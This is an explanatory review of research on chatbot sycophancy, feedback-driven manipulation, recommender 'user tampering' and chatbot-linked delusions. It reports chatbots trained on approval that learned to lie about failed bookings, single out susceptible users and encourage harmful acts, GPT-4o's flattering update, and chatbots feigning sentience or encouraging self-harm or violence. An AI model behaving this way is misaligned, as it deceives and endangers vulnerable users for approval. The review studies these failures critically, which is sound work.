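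In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such ratings could change a chatbot's behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour and repeats whatever earns a reward. The reward was a thumbs up from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users to give in to temptation, and the booking chatbot was lying that it had made the booking.

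In these first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and to respond properly to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

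Safeguards helped only partly. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but the booking chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, for instance asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

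All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results are good evidence that training reproduces what is rewarded, but much weaker evidence about long-term manipulation, because most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, though the training was unstable and a better method might have given a different result.

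Other studies partly fill these gaps. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used real evaluators working under time pressure. Training a model on human feedback made the evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task, but did not make the model better at either. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for audiences. The audiences were again simulated, but nobody had told the models to make things up. After training, the models' social media posts gained 7.5 per cent in engagement and contained 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

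### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally tested this on real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published two accounts of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* on 2 May. According to the second, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

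OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and left others on the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. The New York Times later reported that users in the test had been more likely to return daily to the new version (*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, November 2025).

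This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was only one of several changes. But it closely matches what Williams and colleagues predicted from simulations five months earlier. The case also shows that a company can select for return visits by choosing which version to release, even without training on them directly.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

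The largest body of evidence on real use comes from the study by Sharma and colleagues that introduced "situational disempowerment". They sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out plainly technical conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one.

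Severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Most often the user looked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

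These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, rather than harm itself. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. A summary of roughly 50 such cases describes people who believed that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements, and some had lost money or got into legal trouble. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people can act on a belief without coming back to tell Claude. But a single transcript can't show what someone would have believed without the chatbot.

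To track trends over time, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1 per cent of rated conversations in August, then partly declined. The rise roughly followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people who chose to rate conversations may have changed. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

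Across the whole set, 79.8 per cent of ratings were thumbs up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had adopted false beliefs. It was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Regret followed a similar pattern, with users voicing it more often over messages Claude had drafted than over false beliefs.

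Part of the higher approval of flagged conversations may come from timing. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while flagged conversations became more common. Comparing flagged conversations with one average for the whole period would therefore make their approval look up to about four percentage points higher, even if users were indifferent to the distortion. The higher approval held across subjects, but timing could still explain part of it.

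Anthropic also does not train Claude on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 candidate replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A developer can therefore weaken the link between what users reward and what the model learns, but this preference model did little to discourage disempowering replies.

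### Whether false beliefs bring people back

Because of their false beliefs, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres had a reason to return to ChatGPT that they would not have had if it had answered them correctly. But journalists wrote about these men because their use was extreme. Someone who lost interest in a grand theory after one evening would not have made the news. Other false beliefs drive customers away, such as the belief that chatbots are useless.

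More systematic evidence is limited. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-world Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues at the chatbot company Chai Research selected replies according to how likely they were to keep people talking. Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. This shows that a company can tune a chatbot to bring people back, but not that false beliefs contributed to these increases.

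Sharma and colleagues looked at whether subjects became more popular in the months when conversations about them had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations rest on about 14 monthly figures, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. The claim that false beliefs increase use has the least direct support of the four premises. Companies could test it with their retention records.

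### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a video service shows a man ten videos a week and counts his clicks. He likes gardening and clicks on four out of ten gardening videos. He clicks on only one in ten videos claiming that the government is poisoning the soil, but after two weeks of being shown nothing else, he would believe the claim and click on eight in ten. Over *n* weeks, showing him only gardening videos gets 4*n* clicks. Showing him only the soil videos gets 2 clicks in the first two weeks and 8 a week afterwards, or 2 + 8(*n* − 2) in total.

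| Period counted | Serve his taste | Change it, and he stays | Change it, and he may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 weeks | 40 | 66 | 56 |
| 52 weeks | 208 | 402 | 150 |

If he never leaves, changing his taste produces more clicks in total from the fourth week onward. In the last column, he has a 5 per cent chance each week of abandoning the service once he is convinced, perhaps because he learns the truth or his wife objects. Changing his taste then produces more clicks over ten weeks but not over a year. If the chance were 2 per cent a week, it would produce more over the year too, about 256 clicks to 208. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the fourth premise is too simple. Creating a false belief can increase total clicks over a longer period but reduce them over a still longer one, depending on how often the belief leads people to leave.

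Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the general theory. They represent everything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and emotions, as a state of mind θ that the system's actions can alter. If R(θ) is the reward that a person in state θ would give for what the system does, then a system trained on reactions as they occur maximises

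R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

and can raise the later terms by changing θ. In their example, showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob earns −100 at first, because he dislikes them, and +100 at each later step, because he has become a conspiracy theorist. Leaving him alone earns nothing. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

Judging everything by what Bob wanted at the start removes the system's reason to convert him, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and it is closer to entrenchment than the original problem. They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that in many cases the system should do nothing.

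In recommender systems, this strategy is called "user tampering". Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define it as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to maximise long-term engagement. In their causal model, recommendations affect the user's opinions, which the system can't observe, and those opinions affect later clicks. Changing what the system records about the user does not easily remove this causal path. In their simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then recommend content that matched their polarised views. Because the simulated users were designed to be polarisable, the result shows that an algorithm can discover this strategy when it is available, but not how often real users could be polarised this way.

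A developer might try to avoid the problem by training the system to maximise only immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this protection is fragile. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change an algorithm causes in the data it later receives, as when a news feed changes its readers' interests. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the algorithm does not act on it.

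In one of their tests, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting against its own past self. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A short-sighted algorithm should defect every time, and their basic algorithms nearly always did. The researchers then ran many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These populations often learned to cooperate, even though each copy learned only from its immediate reward. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, mostly cooperated in three of five runs without this selection.

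Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where selection among copies made readers' interests change faster and further. A company also selects among copies when it tests several versions of a chatbot and releases the one people return to most. It might therefore get some of the effects of long-term optimisation even if it trains the model only on immediate approval. Selection among a handful of versions is much weaker than in these experiments, but the company repeats it with each release.

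Developers could also reduce the incentive. Moving the algorithms between different environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users before release and penalising unwanted changes. In simulation, the penalised systems changed users in ways much closer to those the paper counts as safe. A company would first have to decide which changes are unwanted, a problem Carroll and colleagues could not solve.

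### Recommender experiments on real people

Several large experiments have found little evidence that engagement-driven feeds change what people believe. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones in the three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. A companion study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

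Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the "filter bubble", the idea that recommendations trap people among views they already hold. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations for nearly 9,000 participants. The slant affected what people watched but had only limited effects on their policy opinions.

Other experiments have found that changing people's social media feeds can change their political attitudes. When Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered the amount of hostile partisan content in people's X feeds for ten days, feelings towards the opposing party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, switching people to X's algorithmic feed shifted some of their political views to the right.

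These results count against the idea that feeds easily change political opinions. They are weaker evidence about a belief like Brooks's, because party loyalties form over many years and people hear about politics from many sources, whereas Brooks's theory did not exist until the chatbot helped him invent it. The experiments also compare averages across thousands of people, so they could easily miss severe effects on a few. Williams and colleagues produced that pattern when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

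### The commercial value of trust

A company that misleads its customers may lose them, as in the last column of the table. *Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business* (Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, 2015) showed a similar effect in Google's search advertising, where people who see poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore all advertisements. Once Google measured that long-term loss, it halved the number of advertisements in mobile search. OpenAI likewise withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, although the A/B test had favoured it.

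But this incentive depends on users noticing that they have been misled. People can tell when an advertisement wasted their time, but someone with a false belief may be slower than others to recognise it. Competition also pushes companies to focus on the short term. The Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and that the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Some users had campaigned to keep GPT-4o. The need to keep customers' trust gives companies much less reason to remove flattery that customers enjoy than flattery they find embarrassing.

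### Sycophancy in newer models

Developers have reduced sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode, at least by their own measures. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on a test designed to provoke them. Progress since then has been uneven.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave recent models multiple-choice questions along with a user's suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. Not all of this was sycophancy, because the user was right and the model wrong in half the questions. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 per cent of the time and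 Sonnet 5 98 per cent. Opus 5 deferred less to users, but it was also less willing to accept a justified correction. Instructing models not to be sycophantic had the same effect.

The study also challenges the usual explanation that sycophancy is an attempt to win approval. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to whatever claims appear in a conversation, including the user's.

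This doesn't show that training on approval is harmless. A model could have learned the habit because raters rewarded agreement, and then apply it even when no one is rating it. But if the habit is part of how models use information in general, changing the reward may not remove it. The tests also used factual questions with known answers. A model that sticks to its answers on those could still agree with a user's theory about his neighbours, where it has no answer of its own.

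## How a chatbot's agreement can build confidence in a false belief

A chatbot that agrees too readily can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from whatever it reports, according to a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues. The effect is much smaller when the user knows what the chatbot is doing and can discount its agreement, as people do with a friend who praises everything.

### One round of conversation

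The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In this example vaccines are safe, but the user starts out 50 per cent confident that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
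2. The bot receives two pieces of data that she can't see, perhaps a study of vaccines and autism and a report of one child's reaction to a flu jab. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot picks something to report. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and may invent it.
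4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The bot gives the sycophantic reply with probability π and the impartial one otherwise. It isn't designed to persuade her of either answer, and it isn't given the true one.

A "naive" user assumes that the bot is impartial. She would expect a report of danger 60 per cent of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40 per cent of the time if they were safe, so each such report multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A report of safety divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic" spiral if she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, that takes 12 more reports for the false answer than against it, which bring her odds to about 130 to 1.

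An impartial bot rarely makes a user confident in a false belief, because only 40 per cent of its reports support that belief. A bot that can invent facts can support any view she states. More surprisingly, a sycophantic bot can often support her view while reporting only true data. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it needs only one of its two facts to support her, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent.

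The bot also agrees with her when she states the true view, so the overall effect depends on what she already believes. The table shows the chance that an always-sycophantic bot's next reply supports the false answer. Chandra and colleagues do not report these figures, but the figures follow from their settings.

| Her confidence in the false answer | Impartial bot | Sycophantic, true reports only | Sycophantic, free to invent |
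|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

Once the chance that a reply supports the false answer passes 50 per cent, the user's confidence in that answer tends to rise, which makes the next confirmation more likely. With a bot that says only true things, this tipping point comes when she is about 71 per cent confident in the false answer. Three early reports that happen to favour the false answer would take her past it. Below the tipping point, the same bot moves her towards the truth faster than an impartial bot would. When she is 10 per cent confident in the false answer, 79 per cent of its replies support the true one, compared with 60 per cent from an impartial bot. So sycophancy strengthens true beliefs too, and a user who happens to lean the right way will become certain sooner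 than her evidence warrants.

### Inventing, selecting and warning

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. With naive users and a bot that could invent data, almost no conversations spiralled into confidence in a false belief when the bot was impartial, but half did when it was always sycophantic. Even at a sycophancy level (π) of 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of the false reports alone. Restricting the sycophantic bot to true reports made spirals less common but did not eliminate the effect.

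The researchers then simulated an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic bot picks its reports but not how often it does so (π). She has to estimate π and the answer to her question together. Spirals became much rarer. With the inventing bot, they were significantly more common than with an impartial bot only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and they declined from 0.6 upwards.

Very frequent sycophancy is easier to detect. If the bot's reports change sides whenever the user does, she can work out that they carry little information and ignore them. Her confidence then stays near 50 per cent, so she learns little from the bot but isn't misled. A bot that flatters her only some of the time also gives her real information, so she has reason to keep listening, and she comes to believe some of the invented confirmations too.

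Informed users did worse with the bot that told only truths than with the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. When a user states the false view, a bot that can report only one of two real facts will have none that supports her 36 per cent of the time. It then has to contradict her, which makes it look independent.

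The danger to an informed user is nevertheless small. If she interprets the evidence correctly, she should be right about 99 times in 100 when she is 99 per cent sure. So if she starts from even odds, her chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the false answer is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The rate can reach one in two for naive users. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when a chatbot has many users, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

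They also cite a benchmark called SycEval as evidence that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes cases in which a model moved from a wrong answer to a right one. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that benchmark gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistake in only about 15 per cent of cases.

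### What the model leaves out

The simulated user learns only from the chatbot. If she also found one fact elsewhere for every reply, as strong as the reply and with the same 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, her tipping point with an always sycophantic bot that reports only true data would rise from 71 to about 92 per cent. With two outside facts per reply, there would be no tipping point, and her confidence in the false answer would tend to fall from any level. A bot that invents data is harder to counter, because two outside facts per reply would raise her tipping point only from 50 to 70 per cent. The model therefore applies best to someone like Allan Brooks, who spent most of his waking hours in the chat.

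The tipping point also affects whether a belief recovers after a correction. Suppose a friend argues the user down from 99 to 80 per cent confidence, and she then talks only to the truthful sycophant. Her confidence will tend to climb again. If the friend gets her down to 60 per cent, the same chatbot will tend to talk her out of the belief altogether.

Real chatbots may protect a belief better than the bot in the model, which supports whatever the user said last, including any doubt she voices. When Brooks asked for reality checks, ChatGPT reassured him about the theory each time. Eugene Torres's experience is closer to the model, because when he confronted his chatbot, it agreed with him and produced a confession.

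The naive user also treats every reply as independent evidence. A hundred agreeable replies may all repeat one consideration, and a person who noticed this would count it once. Someone who pays little attention to chatbots would resist a sycophantic one better than the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Chandra and colleagues therefore seem wrong, in the naive user's case, to describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist.

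A starting probability of 50 per cent is also too high for outlandish beliefs. A woman who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she had discovered a new mathematics would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99 per cent. At first she would nearly always state the sceptical view, and the bot would agree with it. The model explains how a suspicion becomes a conviction better than it explains how the suspicion arises.

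### Experiments on people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tests a similar process on 557 people. It adapts a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover the hidden rule behind a set of three numbers. Some participants used a chatbot that gave examples confirming their current guess, some used one that gave contradicting examples, and others used a GPT model with no special instructions. The unmodified model raised people's confidence and hindered their discovery of the rule about as much as the one told to confirm their guesses. People who received examples chosen without regard to their guesses found the rule about five times as often as those using the unmodified model. As with the truthful sycophant, the examples could mislead people even if every one was accurate. One limitation is that participants had little reason to care about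 the rule.

Political opinions are harder to shift than guesses about numbers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which more than 3,000 people had short conversations with chatbots about political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. When the researchers separated two parts of sycophancy, they found that one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants tended to regard the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so they were more like users who are unaware of sycophancy than users who know about it.

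The largest published effects concern personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first of the two experiments detailed in the October 2025 preprint, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. Asked to rate how much they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the reply that took their side averaged roughly 5.3, compared with 3.3 for the others, a difference of 2.04 points.

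In the second, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the sycophantic version to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models did. It left people more convinced that they were right, by 1.04 points (about 5.2 instead of 4.2), and less willing to make amends. Participants rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. Personality, attitudes to AI and demographic background made little difference to the effect.

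Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people less sure of themselves. This matters most in the first experiment, where the comparison reply told people they were at fault. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. The experiments show that an agreeable chatbot can leave ordinary people more sure of themselves than a franker one does, by about one point on a seven-point scale. That is a much smaller change than coming to believe that one is trapped in a simulation.

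### The chat logs of 19 users

An experiment that tried to produce delusions would be unethical, so *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involve discussions of AI sentience. Three users felt that someone was watching them, and one user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

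The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for kinds of message. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model label every message. These are some of the main rates.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attaches grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
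| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with some mark of sycophancy at over 70 per cent in one part of their paper and over 80 per cent in another. Neither figure is as damning as it sounds, because restating what someone has said counts as sycophancy here, and good therapists and patient call-centre workers do that routinely. The messages about grand significance are more telling. In one, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

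Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed romantic or friendly affection for it. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Conversations also tended to last longer after these subjects came up. The researchers estimated how much longer the conversation continued after each message, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 per cent longer. These declarations may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more inclined to make them.

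One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. A fresh chat had helped Brooks, but this user carried the old context into every new one. The chatbot later claimed that the message had created a "symbolic consciousness". Another participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of one of the characters.

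The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17 per cent and 33.3 per cent.

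These users volunteered because they had suffered harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so the sample doesn't represent chatbot users in general, or even troubled ones. The researchers also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Those heavy users may also receive flattery, name their chatbots and talk late into the night, so we can't use the rates to identify which messages are dangerous.

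Gemini's labels add further uncertainty. On a test of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.566 against the human majority, while the human raters scored 0.613 among themselves. When judging whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, Gemini scored only 0.08. Two researchers checked all 133 messages it had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

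### Cause, trigger or subject matter

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might bring on or worsen an illness in someone already vulnerable. It is also possible that the person would have fallen ill anyway, and the chatbot merely became the subject of the delusion.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) leans towards the second and third possibilities. It draws on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. The content of delusions changes with the times. In 1810, for example, a London doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was controlling him. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Beliefs about sentient chatbots may likewise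 occur in several illnesses that otherwise have little in common.

Unlike Matthews's air loom, a chatbot replies to the person using it. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that delusions about technology are old, but argue that it is new for the technology to help build the delusion. In the typical reported case, someone begins with everyday use and gradually develops unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms and elaborates. Most of these patients have delusions without the other common signs of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disordered speech.

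In *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for shared delusion, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop between user and chatbot. A user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot adapts to it and returns it in a more confident form. This strengthens the user's belief, which shapes the next message and then the next reply. The researchers, two of whom had seen similar dynamics in their own psychiatric patients, think some people are at particular risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer and have fewer others to contradict them.

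To test the idea, researchers simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, in one of six styles from paranoid to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, so this is evidence about how language models respond to each other, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be paranoid. They describe much of their account as speculative.

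Nielsen and Osler object to the name "technological folie à deux" because a chatbot has no psychotic illness to pass on, and in many of the reported cases the user had the idea first. Dohnány and colleagues had already said they weren't suggesting that chatbots hold beliefs, so the dispute is mostly about a metaphor. The loop requires only that the user's and the chatbot's words influence each other.

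Individual cases seldom show whether a chatbot caused a person's delusion. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged her, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, she relapsed after stopping the medication and resuming the stimulants, while still using chatbots heavily. Even after seeing her recover and relapse, her doctors could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the other causes.

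The evidence is strongest for the possibility that chatbots can worsen or help to trigger delusions in vulnerable people. In Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, Moore similarly described the danger for a user who is "primed for delusion". It is not known whether a chatbot can produce psychosis in someone with no particular vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues found that personal traits hardly mattered, but they measured how sure people were of being right in a quarrel, and the result may not extend to psychosis.

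Some of what people call AI psychosis may not involve delusions in the clinical sense. The standard American diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. The ideal reasoner in the model of Chandra and colleagues always changes her mind in proportion to the evidence as she understands it, so by this definition she is never deluded, however wrong she becomes. Brooks's belief was not fixed either, since a second chatbot helped to talk him out of it. Many of those affected may be better described as badly misled, as the reasoner in the model is, than as deluded.

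### How common the cases are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Au Yeung and colleagues report. This is the most widely quoted estimate, but nobody outside the company has validated it, and it doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill and used it that week.

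Mental illness is common enough to account for all of OpenAI's figure. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects roughly 1 in 300 people. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than 2.6 million of them would have schizophrenia, not counting those with bipolar disorder. The figure therefore shows that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, which matters for how OpenAI designs it, but it is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

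Counts of known cases, such as the Human Line Project's total of almost 300, miss people who never came forward or whose doctors never asked. Chandra and colleagues write that reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose records suggested a chatbot may have played a harmful part.

Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy people, clinics would probably have seen many more cases by now. This is evidence against a large effect, but clinics could miss a small one. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019), in *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17*, put the ordinary rate at about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If chatbots added one more per 100,000 users, a clinic would hardly notice the rise from 27 to 28, but there would be 8,000 additional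 cases a year among 800 million users.

### Whether "AI psychosis" is a useful category

Almost everyone in the clinical debate dislikes the term "AI psychosis", though some would keep a version of it. Nielsen and Osler argue that it covers too much. In 2025, Au Yeung and other researchers defined it broadly enough to include any psychiatric symptom that began or worsened after heavy use of AI. By that definition, a man whose chatbot aggravates his anxiety and insomnia has AI psychosis, even if he knows his worries are excessive. People also apply the term to users who fall in love with a chatbot, which Nielsen and Osler regard as a fairly predictable response to a product designed to invite attachment.

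The longer form, "AI-induced psychosis", means that AI caused the psychosis, which nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare using the term to diagnosing "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may well contribute to a breakdown, but psychiatrists don't name the illness after it.

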